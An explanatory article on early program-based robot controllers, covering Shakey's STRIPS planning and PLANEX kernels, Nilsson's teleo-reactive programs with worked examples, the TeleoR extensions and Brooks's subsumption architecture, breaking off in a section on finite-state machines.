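# Early program-based robot controllers, from teleo-reactive programs to evolved control code

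## Robot control programs and the claims made for them

A robot's controller turns sensor readings and any stored information into motor commands. Before deep learning, most robots ran on explicit programs of tests and actions, which engineers wrote by hand, derived from a statement of goals, or evolved through automated search. Such programs controlled laboratory robots from the late 1960s onward and, by 2007, drove full-sized cars through a mock town. Their developers disagreed about what makes a good control program, and each school gave its own reasons why people could understand and trust the result. The subject is current again because machine-learning researchers now produce program-based controllers as an alternative to neural networks, and they make similar claims about these programs.

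### A robot crossing a room

The controller of a wheeled robot that has to cross a room and stop at a door runs a loop: it reads the sensors, chooses an action and sends it to the motors. The rule for choosing the action, whatever its form, is the robot's policy. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose policy includes reversing when it meets stairs. In the simplest notation, a policy is a function $\pi: S \to A$ from situations to actions. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, use a more general form whose input is the whole history of the robot's observations and actions, so an action can depend on something the robot passed a minute earlier.

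Control programs usually combine primitives rather than set motor voltages directly. Primitives are ready-made tests and actions, such as "path is clear" or "roll forward", that engineers supply first. A three-line program may therefore depend on a great deal of vision code outside those lines.

The most obvious program for the room is a fixed sequence: turn 30 degrees left, roll six metres, stop. It works if the wheels grip, no chair is in the way and the door is where the map shows it. If the wheels slip, the program still finishes, but the robot stops short of the door. Alternatively, the program can choose an action on every pass of a loop. It compares the robot's heading with the direction of the door, turns the robot while they differ, rolls it forward while they agree, and stops it on arrival. This version doesn't specify a distance, so a slipping wheel only delays the robot. If the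 robot is knocked off course, it detects the wrong heading on the next pass and corrects it. In *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control* (1994), Nilsson calls "move forward one meter" a discrete action and "move" a durative one, because it continues until conditions change. The reactive program needs usable sensor readings many times a second, and it still fails if a chair is in the path, because it has no instructions for handling obstacles.

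### What people now claim for policies written as programs

A programmatic policy is a policy expressed as a program in a defined language, and not as the weights of a neural network, the mass of numbers that training adjusts. The term became prominent with the 2018 paper by Verma and colleagues, whose main test case was a simulated racing car. The language is usually a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language for one kind of task, and a grammar lays down which texts count as programs in it. For the robot in the room, a DSL might consist of two lines:

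```
E ::= stop | roll | turn | if B then E else E
B ::= at-door | facing-door | path-clear
```

A search program can generate candidates by applying these rules repeatedly and keep those that score well. Formally, Verma and colleagues look for the program $e^* = \arg\max_{e \in [S]} R(e)$, where $R(e)$ is the program's expected total reward and $[S]$ is the set of programs that the designer's grammar permits. The search cannot find a program outside $[S]$, however long it runs. If "path-clear" were deleted from the second line, for example, no program in the language could tell a chair from open floor. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, make the same point about a widely used grid-world language, whose sensing functions determine what the agent can observe. The language's control structures also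 limit what the search can find. *DiPRL* (2026) uses a language with if-else but no loops, and acknowledges that on tasks that need repetition the method may settle on a readable but inferior program. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) criticizes the reliance on DSLs because a good one takes careful design and limits what a policy can express. For these reasons, some recent systems drop the DSL and have a language model write the controller in ordinary Python.

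Four claims about program-based policies recur: people can read them, they carry over to new situations, their properties can be checked, and people can correct them. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) makes three of these claims in one sentence, hedged with "can be". *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes each of the four about at least one program-based method.

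On readability, *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), a paper on factory scheduling, points out that a user can step through a few conditions and trace the branch that produced a decision. Restricting policies to a small language is also supposed to help them generalize, because the language builds in assumptions about what sensible policies look like and leaves less room for behavior that suits only the training cases. Rajabpour and colleagues dispute that the usual benchmarks show any such advantage. Short programs can be verified because existing verification tools were made for programs of this kind, but *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a theoretical paper that gives verifiability as one of its motives, still lists verification algorithms as a next step.

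Robot programs can be corrected in several ways. *SMT-based Robot Transition Repair* (2020) adjusts the numerical thresholds at which the robot switches from one behaviour to another, without changing the program's structure. *Robot Action Selection Learning via Layered Dimension Informed Program Synthesis* (2020) gives ease of repair as one reason for using no neural components. *Kintsugi* (2026) requires every action to be traceable to specific entries in a stored set of rules, so that someone can edit the faulty entry and validate the change before the robot runs again. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), by Chen, Jain and colleagues, lets a supervisor correct a robot arm in plain English, which a language model converts into code changes.

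### Readable, reliable, verified

A program is readable if a person can predict from its text what the robot will do. Readability therefore depends on the reader as well as the program, and testing it requires asking people for predictions, as *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* does to measure understanding. Most papers on programmatic policies do not include such a test. *DiPRL* and *Scheduling That Speaks* both describe their policies as designed to be human-readable but leave studies with human subjects to future work.

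Reliability is a property of the robot in its surroundings. A reliable robot does its task even when wheels slip, sensors misread and people get in the way. A program can be very readable and still leave the robot very unreliable, as the fixed sequence for crossing the room does.

A program is verified when somebody has proved mathematically that it has a stated property, given a model of the program and its surroundings. The proof doesn't account for anything the model leaves out, such as wheel slip, and it doesn't establish any property that nobody stated. A robot proved never to exceed walking pace may still never reach the door. Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) describe an industrial example in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, which involves programs that control the rolling of hot steel. Their audit proved key safety properties for all 174 programs, yet the best-scoring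 program stalled under unfamiliar operating conditions because none of the properties required it to make progress.

### Shakey: sense, plan, act

The standard design of the 1960s and 1970s put a long stretch of reasoning between sensing and acting. The best-known example was Shakey, a mobile robot that the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) developed from 1966 to 1972. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), a collection of the project's internal reports, describes a vehicle with two driven wheels, a television camera, a range-finder and "cat-whisker" touch sensors, controlled by a large computer over a radio link. Its surroundings were "real, but contrived". The walls were pale, the lighting was even, and the objects were blocks and wedges in uniform red, grey or white, because the vision programs could handle little more.

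Shakey worked in a cycle of sensing, planning and acting. The sensors updated a model of the world, a list of logical statements such as INROOM(ROBOT, R1). A planner searched for a sequence of actions that would make the goal true in that model. An executive program then carried out the sequence, ultimately through primitives such as ROLL and TURN.

The planner, STRIPS, described each action by a precondition, a list of statements to delete from the model and a list of statements to add. Going through a door from room R1 to room R2 requires that the robot be in R1 and that the door connect the two rooms. The action deletes the robot's old location and adds the new one. Suppose the robot is in R1 and its task is to bring a box there from R2. STRIPS first tries to prove from the model that the box is already in R1. The proof fails, so STRIPS looks for an action whose add list includes the missing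 statement and finds "push the box through the door". That action requires the robot to be in the same room as the box. This becomes a subgoal, which "go through the door" achieves. The finished plan is to go through the door into R2, then push the box back into R1.

Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, stored such plans in a *triangle table*, an array that records which facts each step needs and which earlier step, if any, supplies them. From the table one can read off a *kernel* for every step, the set of facts that must be true if the plan is to succeed from that step onward. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, computed the kernels backwards. For a plan of $n$ steps the last kernel, $K_{n+1}$, holds the facts that establish the goal, and for each earlier step

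$$K_i = P_i \cup (K_{i+1} \setminus A_i),$$

where $P_i$ is what step $i$ needs and $A_i$ is what it adds. In the example, $K_3$ says that the box is in R1. $K_2$ puts robot and box together in R2 with a door to R1, and $K_1$ is the starting position.

Before each action, the executive, PLANEX, tested the kernels from the goal backwards and stopped at the first true one, which was the highest-numbered true kernel. If that was the goal kernel, the plan was complete; otherwise PLANEX performed the step belonging to the kernel and tested again. If no kernel was true, it called STRIPS for a new plan. This procedure reproduces the original sequence when everything goes as expected, and otherwise skips steps that have become unnecessary by chance and repeats steps that failed. Fikes traced an imagined run in which Shakey must push three boxes together. The robot bumps into a box missing from its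 model, photographs it and adds it to the model, and PLANEX orders the same journey again, now by a route around the obstacle. Two of the boxes turn out to be touching already, so PLANEX skips the push that would have brought them together. A closed door then makes every kernel false, and STRIPS finds a detour through two other doors.

Fikes compared the kernels to the assertions that computer scientists were starting to use to prove programs correct. As in those proofs, the guarantee is conditional. If kernel $K_i$ is true of the actual room and every action has the effects its description lists, the remaining steps will complete the task. The second condition fails whenever a wheel slips, so PLANEX kept checking.

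The routines underneath the planner had a similar structure. Each was an ordered table of conditions and actions, and the program scanned it from the top and performed the action in the first row whose condition held. The routine for entering the next room included rows for going through an open door if the robot was in front of it, lining up with the door if the robot was only near it, and taking a picture if the robot was near a door whose state was unknown. If none of the conditions held, the robot drove to a point near the door. Routines updated the model instead of returning error messages, and the calling routine then checked the model again. Such a table can make a robot repeat the same actions forever, and the first remedy was a crude one, which was to count how often an action recurred and give up after too many repetitions.

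### Why the planners were too slow

By 1971, SRI had a controller, PLANEX, that chose its action by the highest satisfied condition. But it made this choice only between actions, and it consulted a model of the room that could be out of date. Testing a kernel meant searching for logical proofs, which Fikes warned could take significant computing time, and the table was designed largely to avoid proving the same statement twice. Fikes and colleagues acknowledged that drawing up a whole new plan after every step would have removed many of the difficulties of execution, but they dismissed the idea as "too costly".

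In Shakey's rooms the delay did little harm, because the robot moved very slowly and the blocks stayed where they were. *Some New Directions in Robot Problem Solving*, another 1972 paper by the same three researchers, described the field's plans as linear sequences of actions for single robots with single goals in static environments. The scheme would break down if a person walked about in the room. By the time the program had updated its model, proved a kernel and begun a six-metre roll, the person would have moved, and the program would not choose again until the roll ended or a whisker touched a leg. Faster computers would help, but Nilsson later attributed part of the problem to conventional programming itself. A program that calls a subroutine waits for it to return, and regains control earlier only through interrupts the programmer has provided.

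### The alternatives, to 2007

From the mid-1980s, several groups tried to shorten the path from sensing to action, but they differed in what they gave up to do it. Rodney Brooks at MIT published the subsumption architecture in 1986. It runs layers of simple behaviours at once and lets higher layers override lower ones, and confidence in it comes from getting each layer to work on a physical robot before adding the next. Marcel Schoppers in 1987, and Leslie Kaelbling and Stanley Rosenschein in work they summarised in 1990, kept explicit goals but did the reasoning before the robot runs, so the robot executes a table or circuit whose correctness follows from its derivation. Nilsson returned to Shakey's plan format, which his *Triangle Tables* (1985) proposed as the basis of a general robot programming language. By 1994 this work had led to teleo-reactive programs, short ordered lists of rules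 that he held to be intuitive to write and robust against occasional failures.

The case for fuzzy controllers, which spread through robotics in the 1980s and 1990s, is that their rules use graded words such as "near" and "sharply", much as an experienced operator would. Genetic programming, which John Koza's 1992 book of that name made widely known, uses simulated evolution to write programs, and the case for the surviving program is the score it earns. In the driving competitions that the American defence research agency DARPA held in 2004, 2005 and 2007, large teams engineered the software module by module and relied on long testing in the vehicle to find their mistakes.

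## Teleo-reactive programs

PLANEX chose its next action by finding the highest true condition in a plan, but only once the previous action had ended. Nilsson's teleo-reactive (T-R) programs make the same kind of choice continuously, even while the robot is moving. In his 1994 paper, Nilsson traced the need for this to a difference between control engineers, who think of a controller as a circuit whose output continuously follows its input, and programmers, who think in sequences of steps and in subroutines that keep control until they finish. He wanted the engineers' continuous feedback while keeping features of programming languages such as parameters set at run time, programs that call other programs, and recursion. He also wanted his programs to respond to both current sensor readings and a stored model of the world, which set him apart from some of the behaviour-based researchers of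 the time.

### The ordered list of rules

In its simplest form, a T-R program is an ordered list of rules

$$K_1 \to a_1, \quad K_2 \to a_2, \quad \ldots, \quad K_m \to a_m,$$

where each $K_i$ is a condition on the sensor readings or the model and each $a_i$ is an action. The interpreter scans the list from the top and runs the action of the first rule whose condition holds. Drawn as a circuit, the wire that switches on $a_i$ carries the signal $K_i \wedge \neg K_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \neg K_{i-1}$. The actions are usually durative, so "move" continues until its condition stops being the first true one. That happens when the condition becomes false or when a condition above it becomes true.

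The programmer writes the list backwards from the goal. $K_1$ is the goal itself, and its action is "nil", which means do nothing. $K_2$ is the weakest condition under which $a_2$, if the robot keeps it up, will eventually make $K_1$ true, and so on down the list. Nilsson's example is a simulated robot that has to grab a bar:

```
is-grabbing                     → nil
at-bar-center and facing-bar    → grab-bar
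on-bar-midline and facing-bar   → move
on-bar-midline                  → rotate
facing-midline-zone             → move
T                               → rotate
```

The condition T is always true, and the midline crosses the middle of the bar at right angles. Read from the bottom, the program makes the robot turn until it faces a suitable stretch of the midline, drive to it, turn towards the bar, drive up to the bar and grab it. If another robot shifts the bar halfway through, a lower condition becomes the first true one and the robot continues from there.

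### Why the robot should reach its goal

A T-R program has the *regression property* if, for each rule $i > 1$, there is a higher rule $j < i$ such that continuing $a_i$ while $K_i$ holds normally brings about $K_j$. The program is *complete* if $K_1 \vee \dots \vee K_m$ is a tautology, meaning that at least one condition is true in every situation. A program with both properties is *universal*.

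Nilsson considered it "easy to see" that a universal program always achieves its goal if there are no sensing or execution errors. By completeness, at least one condition is true. Let $K_i$ be the first. If $i = 1$, the robot has reached its goal. Otherwise, the regression property implies that $a_i$ will eventually make some higher condition $K_j$ true. As Nilsson (2001) pointed out in *Teleo-Reactive Programs and the Triple-Tower Architecture*, $K_i$ ordinarily stays true until then, because it is the weakest condition under which the action works. The number of the first true condition therefore falls with every completed action and never rises. It can fall at most $m - 1$ times before reaching 1, or five times for the bar program.

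The regression property includes the claim that each action works, and the argument only chains these claims together. Its conclusion therefore depends on whether they are true of the actual robot in its surroundings. Sensing errors are most damaging at the top of the list. If a faulty touch sensor reports "is-grabbing" while the gripper is empty, the robot does nothing for as long as the false reading lasts.

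Nilsson argued that occasional setbacks only delay the robot, provided that its actions "usually" have their normal effects. He chose not to define "usually" more precisely, though he noted that a probabilistic analysis was possible. In a very simple version, each of the bar program's five steps succeeds with probability $p$, and any failure sends the robot back to the bottom rule. The expected number of steps is then $(p^{-5} - 1)/(1 - p)$. The robot eventually succeeds whether $p$ is 0.9 or 0.5, but it takes about 7 steps on average in the first case and 62 in the second. The formula holds only if failures are independent, so it does not cover problems such as a wheel caught on a rug, which will fail the same way every time.

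*Concurrent Task Programming of Robotic Agents in TeleoR*, Clark and Robinson's paper on an extension of Nilsson's language, describes a robot that may never reach its goal, even though its program is universal by Nilsson's definition. The robot has to get close to a bottle. If somebody moves the bottle away every time the robot is about to arrive, the robot will chase it until the battery runs out. The program also needs a bottle within range of the camera, since its last rule keeps the robot turning until it sees one. In an empty room, the robot would turn forever. So whether a program is really universal depends on the robot's environment as well as the program's text.

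### Driving to a point

Nilsson's program for driving to a place has one parameter, *loc*, the coordinates of the place:

```
goto(loc)
  position = loc                    → nil
  heading = course(position, loc)   → move
  T                                 → rotate
```

The function *course* gives the direction of the straight line from the robot to *loc*. Suppose the robot stands at (0,0) with a heading of 0° and *loc* is (3,4), five units away. The course is $\arctan(4/3)$, or 53.1°. The robot turns to that heading and drives two units, and then somebody pushes it to (3,1) without turning it. Now *loc* is three units away at a course of 90°.

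| Moment | Position | Heading | Course | First true condition | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0,0) | 0° | 53.1° | T | rotate |
| Facing the goal | (0,0) | 53.1° | 53.1° | heading = course | move |
| Just after the push | (3,1) | 53.1° | 90° | T | rotate |
| Facing the goal again | (3,1) | 90° | 90° | heading = course | move |
| Arrival | (3,4) | 90° | none | position = loc | nil |

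After the push, the robot turns another 36.9° and drives the remaining three units. A fixed plan to turn to 53.1° and drive five units would have sent it three more units in the old direction, to (4.8, 3.4), 1.9 units from the goal.

As written, the equality tests work only in an ideal circuit, where the turning robot's heading passes through exactly 53.13° and "move" switches on at that instant. A computer that reads the heading after every one-degree step gets 53° and then 54°, so the robot spins forever. The heading test therefore needs a tolerance, such as within 1° of the course. The position test needs one too, because a real robot almost never lands on the exact point. Without a tolerance, it would drive past, the course would change by about 180°, and the robot would turn back and miss again. Even with tolerances, a robot at the edge of one can switch repeatedly between moving and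 turning. The usual solution is hysteresis, a stricter threshold for starting an action than for continuing it. For example, the robot might start moving when it is within 1° of the course and keep moving until it is 5° off. Nilsson assumed that the bar-grabbing robot's conditions had some hysteresis, but he did not write it into the program.

Without its last rule, *goto* still has the regression property but is no longer complete. At the start, with a heading of 0° and a course of 53.1°, neither of the remaining conditions holds, so the robot stands still. If it had started out facing the goal, it would have set off correctly but stopped for good after the push to (3,1). Adding an always-true last rule easily makes any program complete, but that rule's action must still eventually make an earlier rule's condition true. Ending *goto* with "T → nil", for example, would make it complete, but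 the robot would still not move.

### Programs that call programs

The action in a rule can itself be a T-R program. Nilsson's *amble* uses *goto*, and also calls itself, to get a robot around obstacles:

```
amble(loc)
  position = loc              → nil
  clear-path(position, loc)   → goto(loc)
  T                           → amble(new-point(position, loc))
```

The test *clear-path* is true when nothing blocks the straight line between two places. If the line is blocked, *new-point* supplies an intermediate place to one side of the obstacle. For example, if a cabinet stands between the robot at (0,0) and its goal at (3,4), *new-point* might supply (3,1). The robot then calls *amble* again with (3,1) as the goal. That path is clear, so the inner *amble* calls *goto*, and the robot sets off on a course of 18.4°.

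Three programs are now active, and the interpreter keeps testing the conditions of all three. When the robot reaches, say, (2.1, 0.7), it has a clear line past the cabinet to its goal at (3,4). The second condition of the outer *amble* becomes true, the inner programs end, and the robot turns to a course of 74.7° and drives straight to the goal without visiting (3,1). If somebody moved the cabinet away, the switch would happen sooner. Nilsson attributed the "great robustness" of T-R programs to this ability of higher programs to redirect control, together with the continuous updating of parameters.

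Nilsson presented *amble* as an illustration of recursion and noted that it does not necessarily find the shortest path. How well it works depends on its perceptual functions. It has no memory of where the robot has been, so if *new-point* considered only the nearest obstacle, a robot in a dead end could move back and forth between two intermediate points indefinitely.

### Circuits built while the robot runs

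Nilsson used the term *circuit semantics* for the idea that running a program builds, at least conceptually, the circuit that controls the robot. In the cabinet example, the inner *amble* creates the circuit for going to (3,1) when it selects *goto*. That circuit is discarded as soon as the outer program switches, while the circuits above it keep working throughout. Other researchers compiled their circuits before the robot started, so they had to include circuitry for every contingency that might arise in any run. A T-R circuit has to cover only the current parameter values, so a short program can be universal without needing a vast circuit.

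For its experiments, Nilsson's group wrote the programs as conditional expressions in LISP instead of building physical circuits. On each pass, the computer evaluated the conditions and carried out a very short increment of the selected action before starting again. It therefore sampled the world at irregular intervals. The programmer can ignore the sampling only if the world changes slowly compared with the time a pass takes, and Nilsson recommended T-R programs only for such cases.

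How often a teleo-reactive program must check its conditions depends on the robot's speed and the program's tolerances. A robot moving at half a metre per second travels 5 cm between checks if the program makes ten per second. If the goal condition is true anywhere within 10 cm of the goal, at least one check will happen while the robot is in that zone. At one check per second, the robot travels 50 cm between checks and can cross the whole 20 cm zone without the program detecting that it has arrived.

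### Trees

Often more than one action can achieve the same condition, as when a robot can reach a corridor through either of two doors. Nilsson represented such cases as a tree with the goal at the root, a condition at every other node, and an action on each link towards the root. Among the nodes whose conditions are true, the interpreter picks the one closest to the root, or the one with the lowest estimated cost of reaching the goal, and runs the action on the link leading up from it. A fixed rule for breaking ties turns the tree back into an ordinary list, so the argument about reaching the goal still applies.

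Nilsson anticipated the objection that the robot would switch erratically between branches. He replied that if the tree has the regression property and the cost estimate is reasonable, each successfully executed action still brings the robot closer to its goal. This applies only to actions that finish, but a robot halfway between two doors might turn back and forth without reaching either if the door with the lower estimated cost keeps changing. The estimates would therefore need hysteresis, as the heading test does.

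### What the experiments showed

Nilsson's group ran simulations in Botworld, a two-dimensional world in which robots pick up bars and connect them into structures such as triangles. The robots worked only when their goal structure was not intact. If another robot did part of the job, they continued from there. The conditions in these programs referred to a model that the robot built from its sensor readings, so the robot could respond to things it had seen earlier. Nilsson warned that letting T-R actions change the model directly could make the system unstable, because the program would then react to its own output.

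The group also used a physical robot, the Nomadic 100, which had one ring of 16 infrared sensors and another of 16 sonar sensors. A Macintosh II controlled it through a radio modem. The programs made the robot follow walls and corridors in an office building. The group developed and debugged them in the manufacturer's simulator, and Nilsson reported that "very few changes" were necessary for the physical robot. He also reported that the robot kept to its task despite occasional extreme range errors, people sharing the hallways and deliberate attempts to confuse it.

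Nilsson called the experiments preliminary, and his paper doesn't give success rates, the number of runs or a comparison with another kind of controller. Following a wall has no obvious end, so the office runs are better evidence that the programs react well than that they reach goals. Nilsson acknowledged considering only goals of achievement, and left open how a program should avoid some conditions while working towards others. He also mentioned that the programs' robustness could hide their bugs.

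### The costs Nilsson admitted

Nilsson thought the main limitation of T-R programs was the amount of computation they require. At any given moment, most of the conditions a program evaluates are irrelevant or have values the programmer could have predicted. For example, while *amble* drives its robot across an empty floor, it keeps checking that the floor is empty. Nilsson described this as trading computing time for ease of programming. He thought the trade was worthwhile for the middle level of robot control, between the feedback loops that run the motors and the software that sets overall goals.

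Another drawback is that conditions need careful wording. If a condition is stricter than it has to be, the action it sustains may make it false too early. Suppose a programmer adds "and at least one unit from loc" to the moving rule in *goto*. The robot drives from (3,1) to (3,3), where the condition becomes false. The last rule then takes over, and the robot turns on the spot forever, one unit short of its goal. Nilsson pointed out that a program with the regression property cannot have overly restrictive conditions. That is true by definition, but it doesn't help a programmer who is unsure whether the property holds.

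### Decision lists and a neural network

Nilsson intended people to write T-R programs, but he also wanted computers to be able to modify and learn them. He noted that T-R programs are closely related to *k-decision lists*, which Ronald Rivest had studied in 1987. A k-decision list is an ordered list of conditions, each combining at most $k$ yes-or-no features with "and", and each paired with the value true or false. The output is the value paired with the first true condition. Rivest proved that an efficient procedure can learn such a list from a manageable number of labelled examples, and that the learned list will very probably classify nearly all further examples of the same kind correctly.

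T-R programs differ from decision lists only in that they can have more than two outputs. A program with $n$ actions can therefore be encoded in $\log_2 n$ decision lists, each supplying one binary digit of the action's code number. The bar program has four actions and no condition with more than two features, so it needs two lists with $k = 2$. If the codes are 00 for nil, 01 for grab-bar, 10 for move and 11 for rotate, the first list gives 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 for the six conditions in order, and the second gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Rivest's result covers how well a learned list matches its teacher's choices on similar examples, but it does not guarantee the regression property, so a robot with a nearly perfect copy of a good program might still get stuck in some rare situation.

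Nilsson also showed how to write a T-R program as a neural network. The network uses threshold units, which output 1 if the weighted sum of their inputs reaches a set level and 0 otherwise. For *goto*, let $x_1$ be 1 when the robot is at *loc* and $x_2$ be 1 when it is on course. The first layer computes the conditions, so that $k_1 = x_1$, $k_2 = x_2$ and $k_3$ is always 1. In the second layer, negative weights let each true condition block those below it:

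$$u_1 = [k_1 \ge 0.5], \quad u_2 = [k_2 - k_1 \ge 0.5], \quad u_3 = [k_3 - k_1 - k_2 \ge 0.5].$$

Each bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if not. A final layer connects $u_1$ to nil, $u_2$ to move and $u_3$ to rotate. Just after the push to (3,1), both features are 0, only $u_3$ is 1, and the robot rotates. Once it faces the goal, $x_2$ is 1, so $u_2$ becomes 1 and keeps $u_3$ at 0, and the robot moves. The network selects the same action as the rule list in every situation.

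The same policy can be written as three rules or as a set of network weights without changing the robot's behaviour, so programs and networks are less distinct than the usual contrast suggests. Yet in 2001 Nilsson wrote that neural networks were probably unsuitable for robot programs because people would find them hard to understand and modify. He also rejected C, because it would be hard for a machine to learn. His objection to networks is compatible with the equivalence because a person chose every weight in the *goto* network and each unit has a name, whereas training can change the weights until a unit responds to a mixture of features that has no short description. Threshold units can also express some conditions much more compactly than rules can. A single unit can test whether at least three of five sensors detect an obstacle, but a rule list would need ten separate combinations.

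### The triple tower

*Amble* uses *clear-path* but does not compute it, and the 1994 paper left the maintenance of the robot's model to other research. Nilsson's 2001 paper partly fills these gaps with three layered "towers". The perception tower contains rules that derive abstract facts from simple ones, the model tower stores the facts, and the action tower contains T-R programs that consult them. A *truth-maintenance system* deletes any fact as soon as the facts that supported it are gone. This addresses one of Shakey's weaknesses, the out-of-date model, but only for changes the sensors can detect.

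Nilsson's example is a robot hand that builds a tower of blocks. Its sensors report only which block is on what and which block the hand is holding. Perception rules then derive that a block is clear if nothing is on it and the hand isn't holding it, and that certain blocks form a properly ordered tower. The main program takes a list $s$ of blocks from top to bottom:

```
maketower(s)
  s is a finished tower                      → nil
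  s is in order but something is on top      → clear the top block
  s contains only one block                  → move it to the table
  s without its top block is a tower         → put the top block on it
  T                                          → maketower(s without its top block)
```

Suppose the order is A, B, C from top to bottom. At the start, C is on A, A and B are on the table, and the hand is holding D. Only the last condition holds for (A, B, C), so the program calls itself for (B, C) and then for (C). The hand is full, so it first puts D down. It then moves C to the table, B onto C and A onto B, which makes seven pick-up and put-down actions in all. If somebody takes B off C along the way, the model no longer records B and C as a tower, and the hand rebuilds that part.

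Nilsson stated that this system can build any single tower without search, in time polynomial in the tower's height. STRIPS, by contrast, had to search for its plans. Nilsson's system is fast because the programmer put knowledge of towers into the perception rules and the order of the conditions. Its pick-up and put-down actions each run until they succeed or fail, rather than being durative, so the hand cannot react in the middle of a grasp. Nilsson acknowledged that the abstractions, rules and programs all depend on one another, which can make complex systems hard to build.

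### TeleoR and later uses

Coffey and Clark (2006), in *A Hybrid, Teleo-Reactive Architecture for Robot Control*, listed three obstacles to using T-R programs for teams of robots. Each program has a single goal, deliberately keeps very little state, and has no defined way of communicating. The triple tower handled stored information better, but it still had only one program in charge at the top, so switching the robot between tasks remained difficult. Coffey and Clark proposed a planner to choose from a library of T-R programs. The lack of state is an advantage in this scheme, because the planner can suspend a program, let the robot do something else and later resume the program without checking whether the old plan is still valid. Sánchez, Álvarez and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding statecharts into Teleo-Reactive programs to model interactions between agents*, also found plain T-R programs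 difficult and error-prone when agents interact frequently. They added statecharts, which are diagrams of a system's possible states and the transitions between them.

TeleoR, which Clark and Robinson presented in *Robotic agent programming in TeleoR* (2015), is a more thorough extension. Its compiler checks that every action a rule can produce is fully specified and of the right type. Programs can also send messages and store facts. In one application, two bottle-collecting robots exchange counts of the bottles they have gathered and stop when the total is high enough.

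TeleoR also adds *while* and *until* rules to deal with self-defeating conditions. For example, the condition for fetching a block is that the block is somewhere the arm can reach, which becomes false when the arm lifts it. A *while* rule adds a second condition, "the arm is holding the block", that keeps the action going. An *until* rule handles the reverse case, in which the goal comes true too soon. A block is clear as soon as the arm lifts whatever was on top of it, and a plain T-R program could then switch to another action while the arm is still holding what it lifted. The *until* rule makes the arm put its load down first. The drawback of these rules is that the current action may depend on which rule was already running as well as on the present situation.

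A TeleoR program that pursues several goals at once has to share the robot's equipment between tasks. In Clark and Robinson's example, two tasks build different towers at the same time, using two arms and three tables. Each arm can reach its own table and a shared one in the middle. The programmer marks certain procedures as *task-atomic*, and a task can enter such a procedure only when all the arms and tables it needs are free. It can't claim more equipment inside the procedure, so two tasks can never each hold something the other is waiting for. Waiting tasks queue, and none can take equipment that a task ahead of it needs. The programmer still has to make sure that the goals are compatible and that every task-atomic procedure ends in a state that other tasks won't undo. For example, a procedure should end with a block on its tower rather than in the gripper, because another task would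 have to put the block down to use the arm.

Clark and Robinson ran the program in simulation and on a Baxter, a commercial two-armed robot, while a person helped or hindered. Like Nilsson, they offered demonstrations as evidence rather than measured success rates. Clark, Dongol and Robinson later restated the language's key properties in a logic suited to proofs (*Temporal Logic Semantics for Teleo-Reactive Robotic Agent Programs*, 2019), and Clark and Robinson's *TeleoR User Guide* (2021) describes connections to ROS, a widely used set of software for robots.

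More recent uses are further from Nilsson's original. In *An Architecture for a Quantum Teleo-Reactive Robot*, Chella, Gaglio and colleagues (2026) encode sensor conditions in the states of a quantum circuit and measure the circuit to select an action. They tested the idea on recorded data from a wall-following robot and did not claim a working controller or any advantage from quantum computing.

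In *Declarative Reactive Robot Behaviors from Imperative Language Models*, Berenz, Kim and Schölkopf (2026) name T-R programs and Brooks's subsumption architecture as the foundations of rule-based reactive control. Their own language, Playful, also tests its conditions continuously, but the order of its statements doesn't matter. Several actions can run at once, and if two need the same part of the robot, such as its head, the one with the higher priority gets it. They had a language-model coding agent write Playful programs that made the humanoid robot Pepper greet visitors or guard a place.

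The agent tended to revert to the step-by-step style of ordinary programming, which Nilsson had identified as a problem in 1994. It produced working programs with or without guidelines from an expert, but without them it put about half of the decision logic into Python code underneath the script. Berenz and colleagues counted 40 logical elements in the script and 41 in the Python code without the guidelines, compared with 76 and 19 with them.

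## Layered behaviours and the subsumption architecture

In a simple T-R program, one rule acts at a time, and its condition may refer to a stored model of the world. Several years before Nilsson's paper, Brooks was building robots with no central list of rules and no central model. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes a controller made of many small machines that all run at once and send one another messages. The engineer adds these machines in layers, and a higher layer can "subsume" the role of a lower one, which gives the subsumption architecture its name.

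### Building by behaviour

Brooks objected that in a sense-plan-act design like Shakey's, engineers must build every link of the chain before the robot can run at all, and that a later improvement to one link can force changes in its neighbours. He divided the problem by what an observer should see the robot do. His list had eight levels of competence, numbered from 0:

- 0: avoid contact with objects
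- 1: wander without hitting anything
- 2: explore places that look reachable
- 3: build a map and plan routes
- 4: notice changes in the surroundings
- 5: reason about identifiable objects and do tasks with them
- 6: carry out plans that change the world
- 7: reason about how objects behave and adjust plans to suit

The engineer builds a complete controller for level 0, debugs it thoroughly and then never changes it. The next layer reads data from the first and injects signals into it, and the two together achieve level 1. The robot therefore works from an early stage. If a fault appears after the engineer adds a layer, the new layer and its connections are the obvious places to look.

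Unlike Shakey's builders, Brooks made it a principle not to build an artificial environment for his robot. He also used a simulator, but warned that simulators without realistic errors lead to incorrect control programs. Another of his principles was that complex behaviour may reflect a complex environment rather than a complex controller.

In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks argued that explicit models of the world get in the way of simple kinds of intelligence, and that a robot does better to use the world as its own model by sensing again whenever it needs a fact. He had been less strict in 1986, when he called map making crucially important and included planning among his higher levels. In *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998), Gat found it ironic that the best-known break with the sense-plan-act design first appeared as a compatible extension of it.

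### Machines, wires and timers

A finite-state machine is always in one of a fixed set of states, and particular events move it to another. A turnstile, for example, is either locked or unlocked; a coin unlocks it and a push locks it. Brooks augmented such machines with timers and registers, which hold values. Depending on its state, a machine waits for a message or a timer, tests its stored values to choose the next state, computes and stores a new value, or sends a message.

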